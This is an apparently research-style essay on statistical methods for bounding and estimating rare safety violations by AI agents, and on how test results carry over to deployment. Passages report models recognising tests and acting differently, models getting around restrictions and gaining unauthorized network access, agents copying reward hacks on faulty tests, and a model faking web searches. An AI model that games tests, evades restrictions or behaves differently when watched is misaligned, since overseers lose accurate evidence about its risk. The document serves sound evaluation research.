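Chaining bounds limit the highest value of a random process when nearby points have similar values. The best known is Dudley's. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) states Dudley's bound and extends it to processes in which extreme values are more common.

In the simplest case, the n scores, one per step, have mean zero and tails no heavier than those of a standard bell curve. Their expected maximum is then at most √(2 log n), which is 3.5 for 500 steps and 4.1 for 5,000. The scores need not be independent. The bound can grow much faster with heavier tails. If the chance of exceeding x falls only like e^(−√x), the bound grows like (log n)², and going from 500 to 5,000 steps raises it by 88%, compared with 17% in the simplest case.

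Dudley's bound improves on this when many of the scores are nearly the same. It requires a distance between points such that the difference between two scores is unlikely to be much larger than the distance between them. Let N(ε) be the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover all the points. Then, up to a constant,

expected maximum ≤ ∫ √(log N(ε)) dε,

where the integral runs over all ε above zero. The proof picks a few representative points, then more and more closely spaced ones, and reaches every point through a chain of ever shorter links. At each scale it has to control only a limited number of links, so 500 almost identical scores cost little more than one.

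An agent's log rarely comes with a distance between steps that reflects how much their scores differ. Steps 49 and 50 are adjacent, but the agent may read a message at one and empty the folder at the other. If we know only that any two steps may differ greatly, chaining gives no better bound than the one for n separate scores. The tester also needs to know the scores' average in order to subtract it. Violations often have no score that rises gradually.

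Even with a good distance, Dudley's bound limits only the average maximum, while a safety tester wants to know about the worst episode in 1,000. Zhang and colleagues note that such bounds are often too cautious because they account for every point in the set, when the system may visit only a small part of it. Chaining could be more useful for a setting that varies smoothly, such as a monitor's threshold, than for a sequence of tool calls.

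### Checking the condition from samples

To use the drift bound, a tester must show that the expected increase is at most c after every history the agent could reach. Sampled episodes include only some of these histories, and only one next step after each, but the condition applies to the average over all possible next steps.

Suppose one episode in 1,000 contains a misleading message, after which the risk score has a 50% chance of jumping from 0.01 to 1. The expected increase at that point is about 0.5. A test of 300 episodes has a 74% chance of including no such message, in which case every score in the log would be consistent with a drift of zero.

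The bound can survive rare exceptions. If the condition holds everywhere except after certain histories, then

P(score reaches L) ≤ (starting value + cT)/L + P(the episode reaches one of those histories).

This follows from stopping the process when it first enters the exceptional histories. But if the tester knows about those histories only from samples, seeing none in 300 episodes still leaves an upper confidence bound of 1% on the second term, and counting violations directly would give the same figure. The proof needs the drift condition to hold only on average over the episodes that haven't yet reached L, but a tester who estimates that average from samples could just as well count how often the score reaches L.

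A log can provide evidence against the condition more easily than for it. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) considers a robot that moves 1 cm forward or slips 1 cm back at each step. The certificate for reaching the target assumes a 25% chance of slipping, but a slope makes slips more likely on part of the real route.

Their monitor bets on slips with imaginary money. If it stakes half of its money each time, a slip multiplies its money by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. With a 25% chance of slipping, the average multiplier is 1, so the money is a martingale. By Ville's inequality, the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, however long the monitor runs. Raising an alarm at that point therefore keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%. If no alarm sounds, the robot may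 not have reached the slope yet.

*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) fits barrier certificates directly to sampled episodes. Prashant and Easwaran collected 1,000 episodes on each of two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and walking with a four-legged robot. At 99.9% confidence, the upper bounds on the violation probability were 48% for the cart and 41% for the robot. After further training on states near the edge of the certified region, the bounds fell to 15% and 18%.

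In the formula for the bound, each additional adjustable number in the certificate raises the bound by as much as one more observed violation. After 1,000 episodes without a violation, a certificate with 11 adjustable numbers gives a bound of 2.2%, while simply counting the episodes gives 0.7% at the same confidence. Unlike the count, the certificate also shows which states the system is probably safe from. Both methods assume that the test episodes resemble those in deployment.

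### Replacing histories with a few facts

A tester can make the number of histories manageable by assuming that only a few facts about each one matter. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe the state of an agent's environment with yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent can write files or is inside a protected folder. An engineer lists the possible next states for each combination of state and action type, and the frequency of each comes from logs.

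A filter allows only certain actions in each state, and always allows the agent to stop and hand over to a human. Baheri and Wei bound the risk by working backwards from the last step. With no steps left, the risk is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 in any other. With k steps left, it is the highest expected risk with k − 1 steps left, over all permitted actions and all transition probabilities consistent with the logs.

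If the assumptions hold, the result is a supermartingale for every agent that obeys the filter, so a developer can replace the agent without recalculating the bound. If the logs contain too few examples of an action, the calculation treats every listed next state as possible. In a file-system test, this kept the filter safe despite a hazard missing from the logs, whereas a method that relied on the observed frequencies certified an unsafe system. Seven agents using the filter produced no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes.

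Showing that a risk is small still takes a great deal of data. Suppose there are 100 combinations of state and action, each with two possible next states, one of them unsafe. If the logs contain 1,000 harmless examples of a particular deletion, the method's upper bound on the chance that the next one is unsafe is still 6.4% at 95% confidence. Over 20 deletions, the bound exceeds 70%. Lowering the 6.4% to 0.1% would take about four million examples. An engineer who knows that a read-only action can't reach the unsafe state can leave that state off the action's list of possible next states, which removes the risk from the bound without any data. But leaving off a state that the action can reach invalidates the guarantee.

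The method also assumes the Markov property, but Baheri and Wei allow it to hold only approximately. If the transition probabilities of histories with the same facts can differ by η, measured as a sum of absolute differences, the bound rises by at most Tη/2 over T steps. An η of 0.001 corresponds to one transition in 2,000 going to a different next state, and over 500 steps it can add 25 percentage points to the bound.

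*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar model to estimate the ideal risk score. The system learns from recorded runs how an agent moves between states, then calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state onwards. If that probability falls below a threshold, the system stops or warns the agent. Unlike Baheri and Wei's bound, the estimate is based on one agent's behaviour, so a new agent needs a new model.

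Without ProbGuard, a simulated household agent running on GPT-4o-mini behaved unsafely in 41% of runs and completed 59% of tasks. When ProbGuard stopped the agent whenever it estimated the agent's chance of staying safe at below 90%, unsafe runs fell to 2.6%, but completed tasks fell to 10%. When ProbGuard warned the agent instead, 14% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 48% of tasks.

ProbGuard's scores for self-driving software show how far an estimate can be from the ideal. It gave no false alarms on safe runs when the alarm was set at an estimated risk of 70%, but the false-alarm rate was 75% with the alarm at 50%, and 100% at 30%. The ideal score could reach 30% in every safe run only if at least 30% of all runs in those situations ended in a violation. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues attribute the false alarms mainly to the strict thresholds and partly to errors in the learned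 model. The safe runs came from only six scenarios.

They learned each model from 30 runs, but they calculate that guaranteeing an estimated probability within 10 percentage points of the truth, at 95% confidence, would take 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and 530 to about 100,000 for household tasks. The lower figures for driving come from a method that treats unobserved transitions as impossible. An error of 10 percentage points is also too large to distinguish a 1% violation probability from zero.

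More runs would not correct a model that leaves out something important. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues caution that their guarantee covers errors from limited sampling but not errors from a poor choice of states, which can hide delayed effects or dependence on earlier events. For example, a model of the inbox agent might record only whether the user has stated the approval rule and whether the agent is about to delete something. In SCARBench, GPT-5.5 broke such rules about 12 times as often when a long conversation separated the rule from the action and the user didn't repeat it. The inbox model would assign the same risk whether or not this had happened.

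## Estimating violations too rare to appear in ordinary samples

Suppose an agent violates a constraint in one episode out of 100,000. If a tester runs n episodes and counts the violations, the standard error of the estimate, as a share of the true probability p, is about

1/√(np).

To estimate a violation probability of 1 in 100,000 with an error of 10%, the tester needs about 100 violations, which takes about ten million episodes. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure. At ten minutes per episode, that is 190 years of agent time. Ruling out a probability above 1 in 100,000 takes fewer episodes, but the binomial bound still requires about 300,000 without a violation.

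Extreme value theory reduces the number of samples needed by extrapolating from near misses, which requires an assumption about the tail of the distribution. A tester can instead make violations more common and correct for the change, estimate the probability in stages, or search for violations directly. These last three approaches have all worked in published tests, but few of those tests used an agent with tools.

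### Sampling from a changed agent

In importance sampling, the tester changes the agent so that it violates the constraint often, then gives each run a weight that undoes the change. Write P(y) for the probability that the original agent produces trajectory y, and Q(y) for the probability that the changed agent does. V(y) is 1 if y contains a violation and 0 otherwise. Summing over all trajectories,

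episode violation probability = Σ P(y) × V(y) = Σ Q(y) × [P(y)/Q(y)] × V(y).

The last expression is an average over runs of the changed agent, so the tester runs that agent N times, counts each violating run as P(y)/Q(y) and each clean run as 0, and takes the average. This estimate is correct on average as long as the changed agent can produce every violating trajectory that the original can.

Suppose the original agent violates the constraint in one episode out of 100,000 and the changed agent does so in half of its episodes. If the change made every violating trajectory 50,000 times as likely, each one gets a weight of 1/50,000 in the estimate. If 100 runs of the changed agent produce 52 violations, the estimate is 0.52/50,000, or 1.04 in 100,000. Those 100 runs give the same 10% error as ten million runs of the original agent.

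Real changes are rarely so even. Suppose the agent can break the rule either by misreading a message or by forgetting the rule, and each accounts for half of the risk. The changed agent misreads messages in half of its runs but forgets the rule no more often than before. After 100 runs, the estimate is almost always near 1 in 200,000, half the true value, and the weights all look alike. One time in 2,000, the runs include one with a forgotten rule. That run has a weight of 1, so the estimate jumps to 1%, 1,000 times the true value. These rare jumps make the estimate correct on average, but a tester who does the experiment once will probably not see one.

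Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two sources of error. If a share r of the changed agent's runs contain a violation,

(relative error)² = (1 − r + D) / (rN),

where D is the variance of the weights among violating runs, divided by the square of their mean. D is zero if the change is even. In the example with the forgotten rule it is about 25,000, and a 10% error takes five million runs, half as many as plain sampling. The tester can't count on the observed weights to reveal the problem, because the runs with large weights are the ones missing from the sample.

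### Why weights become unstable in long episodes

The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and the environment's responses. The environment responds to a given action in the same way whichever agent took it, so its probabilities cancel. That leaves

weight = [P(action 1)/Q(action 1)] × … × [P(action T)/Q(action T)],

with each probability conditional on everything before that action. The tester doesn't need to know how likely the environment's responses were, but does need the probability of every action under both agents.

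Small differences between the agents multiply from step to step. Suppose the ratio at each step is equally likely to be 10% above or 10% below 1, independently of the other steps. The table shows roughly how many weighted runs carry as much information as one unweighted run, both in this case and for differences of 20%.

| Steps | Ratios of 0.9 or 1.1 | Ratios of 0.8 or 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
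| 50 | 1.6 | 7.1 |
| 500 | 145 | 330 million |

For a language model, an action is a string of tokens, each with its own ratio, so the real product has many more factors.

A tester can lose less precision by changing the agent for only part of the run, since every unchanged step has a ratio of 1. If the inbox agent makes 20 deletions in 500 steps, the tester could change it only at those 20. With differences of 20% at those steps, about 2.2 weighted runs would be worth one unweighted run. But this doesn't make earlier mistakes more common, such as a false entry in the agent's notes that leads to a deletion 200 steps later.

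### Choosing harder tasks

The tester can also keep the agent the same and change the mix of tasks. Each episode then has one weight, the task's probability in normal use divided by its probability in the test, regardless of the number of steps. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to reinforcement learning agents that controlled a simulated car and a simulated humanoid body.

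For example, suppose one inbox job in 1,000 contains a misleading message, and the agent violates the constraint in 1% of those jobs and in no others. The overall probability of a violation is 1 in 100,000. If the tester puts a misleading message in half of the test jobs, each violation has a weight of 1/500, and about 20,000 episodes give an estimate with a 10% relative error.

The hard part is finding out which tasks are dangerous. After training for 300,000 episodes, one of the humanoid agents fell in about one episode out of 110,000, so it provided almost no falls to learn from. Uesato and colleagues trained a predictor on earlier versions of the agent, which fell much more often. They then sampled starting positions in proportion to each position's usual probability times the square root of its predicted chance of failure.

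Estimating the true probability to within a factor of three 95% of the time took 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000, and 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000. In the median case, finding a single failure took 3,100 times fewer episodes than random testing for the humanoid and 198 times fewer for the car.

The method depends on the final agent failing at the same kinds of task as its weaker versions. An older version of the inbox agent could serve as the weaker version, but if training removed its common failures and left different ones, the predictor would select the wrong jobs. Changing the tasks also doesn't help much if violations occur at random on ordinary jobs.

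### Steering a model towards harmful answers

Angell and colleagues kept the question fixed and changed the model with *activation steering*. They recorded the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, calculated the difference between the two averages, and added a multiple of that difference to the activations while the model wrote its answer. A larger multiple produces harmful answers more often, but those answers resemble the original model's harmful answers less. So they also blended the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, and switched back to the original model partway through the answer.

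The experiments covered five chat models and 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a model's safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Importance sampling generally matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers with one-tenth to one-twentieth as many samples, including for probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

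The evidence is weakest for the rarest answers. If the true probability of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000, a set of 10,000 ordinary answers contains one on average and none 37% of the time. The researchers left out requests whose sets contained none, which raises the average reference value for requests at that level to about 1.6 in 10,000. An estimate that closely matched this average would therefore be too high.

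Each estimate also applies only to the exact wording of the request. The researchers had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to get around the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore little help in predicting what users will encounter.

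All of these tests used single answers from models that don't reason first. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns that uses the same product of ratios as above, but they did not test it. Their method also requires access to the model's parameters and a judge that can recognise harm.

### Events as rare as one in a billion

Yang and colleagues retrain the model to make the event more common, without needing examples of the event. The training raises a *surrogate*, a score that the tester can compute even when the event doesn't happen. If the event is the word "Sorceress" appearing in a story, the surrogate is the average log-probability of that word across all positions. A penalty keeps the retrained model close to the original, and the procedure strengthens the penalty when the importance weights become too uneven.

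A surrogate that also rewards harmless runs wastes some samples, but one that misses a kind of violation is worse, because it causes the same hidden underestimate as the forgotten rule. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding the delete command, since every violation of this kind includes one, though they did not try this with an agent.

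Their tests covered 319 events on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, which have about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Most events were the appearance of a particular token in a text of 10 to 50 tokens, with probabilities down to one in a billion. For 50-token texts and probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, estimates came within a factor of ten of the truth 95% of the time with about 1,100 samples from the retrained GPT-2, whereas plain sampling would have needed 92 million.

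Retraining used 38,400 samples per event. Even counting these, the method was over 800 times more efficient than plain sampling for these events, at every plotted text length and accuracy. The gains were much smaller for more complicated events. When three words had to appear in any order, the largest gain was a factor of 11, and for three-word events more common than about 1 in 10,000, retraining used more samples than it saved. In the same study, the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which samples by repeatedly altering complete texts, produced no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

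To check estimates this small, Yang and colleagues needed another way to calculate the true probability. At each position in an ordinary text, they recorded the hazard, which is the model's probability of producing the target token next given the text so far. They summed the hazards until the token first appeared. The average of these sums is exactly the probability that the token appears, and even texts that never contain the token contribute to the estimate.

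A tester could use the same calculation for an agent if every violation began with a recognisable token, such as the name of a delete tool. If the agent had a one in a million chance of calling the tool without approval at each of 20 opportunities, the probabilities in each run would add up to 20 in a million, and a handful of runs would be enough for an estimate. The calculation would probably work less well for an agent that reasons before acting. By the time such an agent acts, it has usually decided whether to delete anything, so the probability is close to 0 or 1, and the rare runs where it is close to 1 don't appear in the sample.

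### Reaching a violation in stages

*Splitting* turns one rare event into several more common ones. The tester chooses a risk score and a series of levels that ends with the violation. With five levels,

P(violation) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(level 5 | level 4),

where each factor is the chance of reaching a level from the one before.

In the inbox example, the tester starts 1,000 episodes and saves each one the moment it reaches level 1. They then start 1,000 new runs from the saved copies, save those that reach level 2, and continue in the same way.

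| Level | What has happened | Share of 1,000 runs that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The approval rule is missing from the agent's notes | 10.4% |
| 2 | The agent has decided to clear out old messages | 9.6% |
| 3 | It has selected messages to delete | 11.0% |
| 4 | It has prepared the deletion without asking | 9.1% |
| 5 | It has deleted them | 10.2% |

The product is 1.02 in 100,000, estimated from only 5,000 runs. If the runs at each level were independent, the relative error would be about 21%, and 4,500 runs per level would reduce it to 10%. The real error is larger because runs that start from the same copy share a history.

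The tester has to be able to save and restore everything the agent can affect, including its context, its files and the mailbox. The tester can do this in a sandbox but not with a live email account. The agent's choices also have to be partly random, because otherwise every copy would continue the same way.

Splitting helps only if the score rises before the violation. If the agent deletes a message without going through the earlier stages, the run counts as reaching all five levels at once. The formula still holds, but splitting does not make such runs more common. If they account for half of the risk, 1,000 episodes will almost never include one, and the estimate will usually be about half the true value. The best score would be the exact chance of a later violation, but nobody can calculate that for a real agent. Uesato and colleagues learned from weaker agents partly because they had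 only a yes-or-no failure signal, with no intermediate levels.

### Learning the score from examples

Engineers have long used a version of splitting called *subset simulation*, in which an expert designs the score. SCARCE instead learns the score, using a neural network that converts each input into a list of numbers. The score measures how close that list is to the lists for known failures. SCARCE sets each level so that about 10% of samples pass, then randomly changes the passing samples to create new ones.

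Wang, Dong and colleagues first tested SCARCE on a program that reads handwritten digits, estimating how often small disturbances to an image changed the answer. The true rate and SCARCE's estimates both averaged 0.40%, while traditional subset simulation gave 0.96%. SCARCE's average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than subset simulation's. But 0.40% is not very rare, and plain sampling can measure a probability of that size to within 10% using about 25,000 samples.

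In the second test, an attacker model kept rewriting harmful requests until Llama-3.1-8B complied. The attacks worked 5% to 25% of the time. The researchers then multiplied this rate by an assumed share of attackers among all users, such as 1 in 1,000. The event was rare only because of this multiplication, so the method never had to find something the model seldom does.

The best score gave estimates within 2.6% of the reference values on average, though those values were themselves uncertain by about 28%. Because a high score doesn't always mean a successful attack, the researchers applied a correction:

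P(successful attack) = P(high score) × precision / recall.

The correction depends on precision, the share of high-scoring cases that are successful attacks, and recall, the share of successful attacks that score high. Both come from labelled examples, so a tester who has never seen a violation can't calculate the correction. When the researchers used the correction from one style of attack on another, the error rose to about 42%.

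SCARCE also comes with what Wang, Dong and colleagues call a high-probability upper envelope. If the estimate at each level is not too high on average, Ville's inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

estimate ≤ true probability / δ

at every level. At 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability. An estimate of 1 in 100,000 then means that the true probability is at least 1 in 2 million, but the inequality sets no upper limit on it. Even an estimate of zero satisfies the inequality, so the envelope gives no assurance that an agent is safe.

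### When an underestimate costs more

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to a model's internal activations. The method fits a probability distribution to the activations that ordinary inputs produce, then moves samples from it, level by level, towards activations that make a chosen token the model's top prediction. This avoids searching through possible texts, but some of the activations the method reaches may not correspond to any text.

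They also propose a way to compare methods when underestimates are more costly than overestimates. If the true probability is q and the estimate is e, the penalty is

loss = ∫ (t − q) / (t + s)^α dt,

where the integral runs from q to e, and the small constant s keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. With s negligible and α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low costs the same as one ten times too high. With α = 2, it costs 4.8 times as much.

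The best-performing method depended on α. The tests used models with one, two and four layers and probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and one in a billion. At α = 1.5, splitting beat the strongest earlier method on two of the three models and tied on the third. At α = 2, the earlier method did better because it tends to overestimate. A tester can calculate this loss only where the true probability is known, so it helps in choosing a method but doesn't make an estimate for a new agent more cautious. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not safety certificates.

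### Searching the agent's possible actions

*Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should search for unsafe behaviour instead of sampling. The paper's system, BOA, builds a tree of what the agent could write, four tokens at a time. It tries a wide range of openings first, then concentrates on the branches that a judge model rates least safe. When a branch contains a valid tool call, a test environment runs it, and the search continues from the result.

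The number of possible trajectories is enormous, so the user sets a *likelihood budget*, ε. A trajectory of n tokens is within the budget if

P(trajectory) ≥ ε × (average probability of the first n tokens of a run).

The comparison with other runs of the same length is necessary because any particular long text is extremely unlikely. The *safety score* is then

S = P(safe and within the budget) / P(within the budget).

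Lin, Suri and colleagues tested four models on 72 prompts from Agent-SafetyBench, with up to ten minutes of search per prompt. (They say they drew six prompts from each of eight risk categories, which would make 48.) Qwen2.5 32B had the highest average score, 0.53, and Llama-3.1 70B had 0.52. Llama-3.1 70B scored 0.88 on prompts that all four models had handled safely in a single run where they always chose the most likely token, so the search found unsafe behaviour that this run had missed.

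They also used BOA to compare defences against seven prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the agent reads. A specific warning about such instructions raised Llama-3.1 8B's score from 0.40 to 0.83, while a general safety reminder lowered it to 0.33.

The safety score can't replace sampling, because trajectories within the budget may be a very small share of those the agent produces. Suppose that at each position the agent writes its most likely token 90% of the time and each of ten others 1% of the time. With ε at one in a million, a 100-token text is within the budget only if at most five of its tokens are not the most likely one. Only 5.8% of 100-token texts are within the budget, and the share falls to 0.05% for 200-token texts.

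If m is the probability that a run stays within the budget and S is the safety score, the episode violation probability lies between m(1 − S) and m(1 − S) + (1 − m). With a perfect safety score and an m of 5.8%, it could be anywhere from 0% to 94%. Lin, Suri and colleagues don't report m, but a tester could estimate it by running the agent normally and counting the runs that stay within the budget.

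The reported scores are even further from being probabilities. In the experiments, the score was the share of explored trajectories that the judge labelled safe, and BOA deliberately explores trajectories that look unsafe, so a score of 0.53 doesn't mean that 47% of runs would be unsafe. For most of the models, the search used about as many tokens as 10 to 20 ordinary runs, but the researchers compared it only with a single run. They haven't shown that it finds more unsafe trajectories than 20 ordinary runs would.

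Search is more useful for finding an example of a violation than for measuring how often violations occur. A tester who finds one unapproved deletion knows that the agent is capable of it, and can use the example to build a modified agent for importance sampling or to choose levels for splitting.

### Short texts and long episodes

Only BOA's tests used language-model agents with tools. The table lists what each test ran and the rarest probability for which the researchers had a reference value.

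| Study | System | Length of a run | Rarest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Simulated car and humanoid | Complete control episodes | About 1 in 110,000 |
| Angell and colleagues | Chat models | One answer | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 | 10 to 50 tokens | About one in a billion |
| Wang, Dong and colleagues | Digit reader; chat model under attack | One image; up to 20 turns | About 1 in 10,000, after rescaling |
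| Parulekar and Liu | Models with one to four layers | One token | About one in a billion |
| Lin, Suri and colleagues | Agents with tools | Several turns | No reference value |

None of these studies estimated a violation probability for a language-model agent over hundreds of steps and checked it against an independent count. The efficiency of Yang and colleagues' method held up well between 10 and 50 tokens, but an episode of 500 steps can easily contain a thousand times as many tokens, along with tool results that differ from run to run. It is still unknown whether any score rises early enough before real violations to provide useful levels for splitting.

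A tester could first check importance sampling or splitting on a violation that occurs in about one episode out of 1,000. Plain sampling would measure that rate to within 10% in 100,000 episodes, and the tester could see whether importance sampling or splitting gives the same answer with far fewer. Either method could still be inaccurate for a violation that occurs in one episode out of a million, because the rarest violations may happen in a different way from the common ones.

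## From test episodes to deployment

Suppose an evaluator draws 3,000 inbox jobs independently, runs the agent on each for 200 steps and finds no unapproved deletion. The zero-failure formula gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.1% on the probability that an episode contains a violation. If a company then runs 10,000 episodes a day, the test result is consistent with an average of anywhere from zero to about ten of them containing a violation.

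The figure of ten a day holds only if deployed episodes resemble the tested ones in everything that affects the risk, including the mix of jobs, their length, the tools and permissions, and the model version. The agent must also behave the same way in deployment as it does when it can tell it is being tested.

### A different mix of jobs

Jobs that were rare in the test may be common in deployment. Let w be the largest factor by which any kind of job is more common in deployment than in the test. Each kind of job contributes its share of episodes times its violation probability to the total risk. No share grows by more than a factor of w, so the deployment risk is at most w times the test risk. If no kind of job becomes more than five times as common, the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.5%.

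The bound needs a separate allowance for kinds of job that the test left out. If these make up 2% of deployed jobs, the evaluator can't rule out a violation in every one of them, so the bound becomes about 2.1%, or 210 episodes a day. An evaluator can estimate both figures by sorting a sample of live requests by kind and comparing the shares with those in the test. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, weight each test case by how much more often it occurs in use than in the test, but their guarantee assumes that the weights are exactly right.

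Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how much an outdated mix of conversations matters for OpenAI's chat models. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. An AI grader measured how often the responses showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and after the release the researchers compared these rates with the rates in live use. Forecasts from recent conversations were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, compared with 2.44 for forecasts from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024.

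Using conversations that were two or three years old made the forecasts only moderately worse. But the forecasts concern single chat responses, and an average error can hide a rare kind of request that causes most of the serious violations.

### Longer episodes

If deployed episodes last 1,000 steps instead of 200 and the hazard is constant, the bound on the chance of a violation in an episode is 1 − 0.999^5, or about 0.5%. But the evidence on long tasks gives little reason to expect a constant hazard, and the hazard could rise as an episode goes on. Without some assumption about steps 201 to 1,000, the test gives no useful bound, because an agent that always deletes messages at step 201 would have passed.

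OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures of this kind in a model built for long tasks. Existing tests had missed the failures, which appeared during limited internal use and led the company to pause access. In one case the model spent an hour finding a way around a restriction that had made earlier models give up, so a shorter test would not have caught the violation. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and it recommends testing on the tasks and lengths that occur in real use. OpenAI does not report how often the failures happened.

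The evaluator can drop the constant-hazard assumption without running more steps. The original test used 600,000 steps, which is enough for 600 episodes of 1,000 steps. If all 600 are clean, the bound is 0.5%, the same as under the constant-hazard assumption. But the test then covers 600 jobs instead of 3,000, so it is more likely to miss a rare kind of job.

### Tools, permissions and versions

Williams and colleagues' largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the rate in live use was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

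To find the cause, they ran GPT-5.4 in the test environment on conversations from its own deployment, so that only the environment differed from live use. Most of the largest errors remained. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

An evaluator can do a similar check before a release, using the agent already in service. If that agent makes some common mistake 20 times as often in live use as in the test environment, a bound from the same environment deserves little trust for the new agent. The check uses common mistakes because violations are too rare to compare.

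Agents are harder to test realistically than chatbots because their tools depend on files and services that change. Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate the tools' responses in coding runs by OpenAI's staff. Another model was shown a real and an imitated continuation and asked to pick the real one. At first, it mistakenly picked the imitation 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, when the imitating model had access to the original run, the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

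An agent's permissions can also differ from what the tester believes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. An evaluator should therefore directly check what the agent's account can reach, both in the test and in deployment, instead of relying on the written settings.

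A new model version can change the risk in either direction. In the ChatGPT data, the rate of hateful content per 100,000 responses was 11.4 for GPT-5, 38.0 for GPT-5.1, 17.8 for GPT-5.2 and 39.0 for GPT-5.4. Many other rates hardly changed, and assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 was about as accurate overall as the simulation.

Rates also drifted while a version was deployed, typically by more than they changed from one version to the next, though updates to the system prompt may explain part of this. For the inbox agent, a "version" should therefore include the model, the system prompt and the surrounding software, and the 0.1% bound no longer applies when any of these changes.

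### When the agent recognises a test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company.

Ordinary safety tests are even easier to spot. In Williams and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9% to 100% of runs from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Many were recognizable from exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". A separate copy of the model made these judgments when asked directly, so they don't show that the model thought about being tested while working. In its own reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs on alignment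 evaluations and in 0.018% of real conversations.

It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being tested, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Abdelnabi and Salem found that the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Li and colleagues point out that a model could also behave worse in a test because it expects no real consequences.

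Suppose, pessimistically, that the agent always obeys the rule when it recognises a test, recognises 90% of test episodes whatever the job, and never mistakes real use for a test. Then only 300 of the 3,000 clean episodes provide evidence about deployment, and the bound is 1%. If the agent recognises 98.9% of test episodes, only 33 clean episodes provide evidence, and the bound is 8.7%.

Building tests from real requests reduces the problem. The simulated conversations in Williams and colleagues' study raised suspicion at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations. An evaluator can also compare how often an agent mentions being tested during evaluations with how often it does so in live use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives similar rates for the model Beam, except on a jailbreak test, but cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

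### Episodes that influence each other

The 3,000 test episodes were independent, but 10,000 deployed episodes may not be. They all use the same model, so one unusual message sent to every customer can trigger the same flaw in thousands of inboxes. Agents that share memory can read each other's false notes, and agents on a team can copy each other's shortcuts.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test, which they could pass only by writing code that the instructions forbade. Agents based on one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 4% cheated when the record showed only honest work, and 94% when it showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

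The effect depended strongly on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Rejecting cheats helped less than one might expect. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

Starting each job with a fresh context may remove much of the dependence between episodes. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, even though its record was empty. When a new agent took over with only the first one's written notes, 39% cheated, not far above the 32% for agents whose first problem had an empty record.

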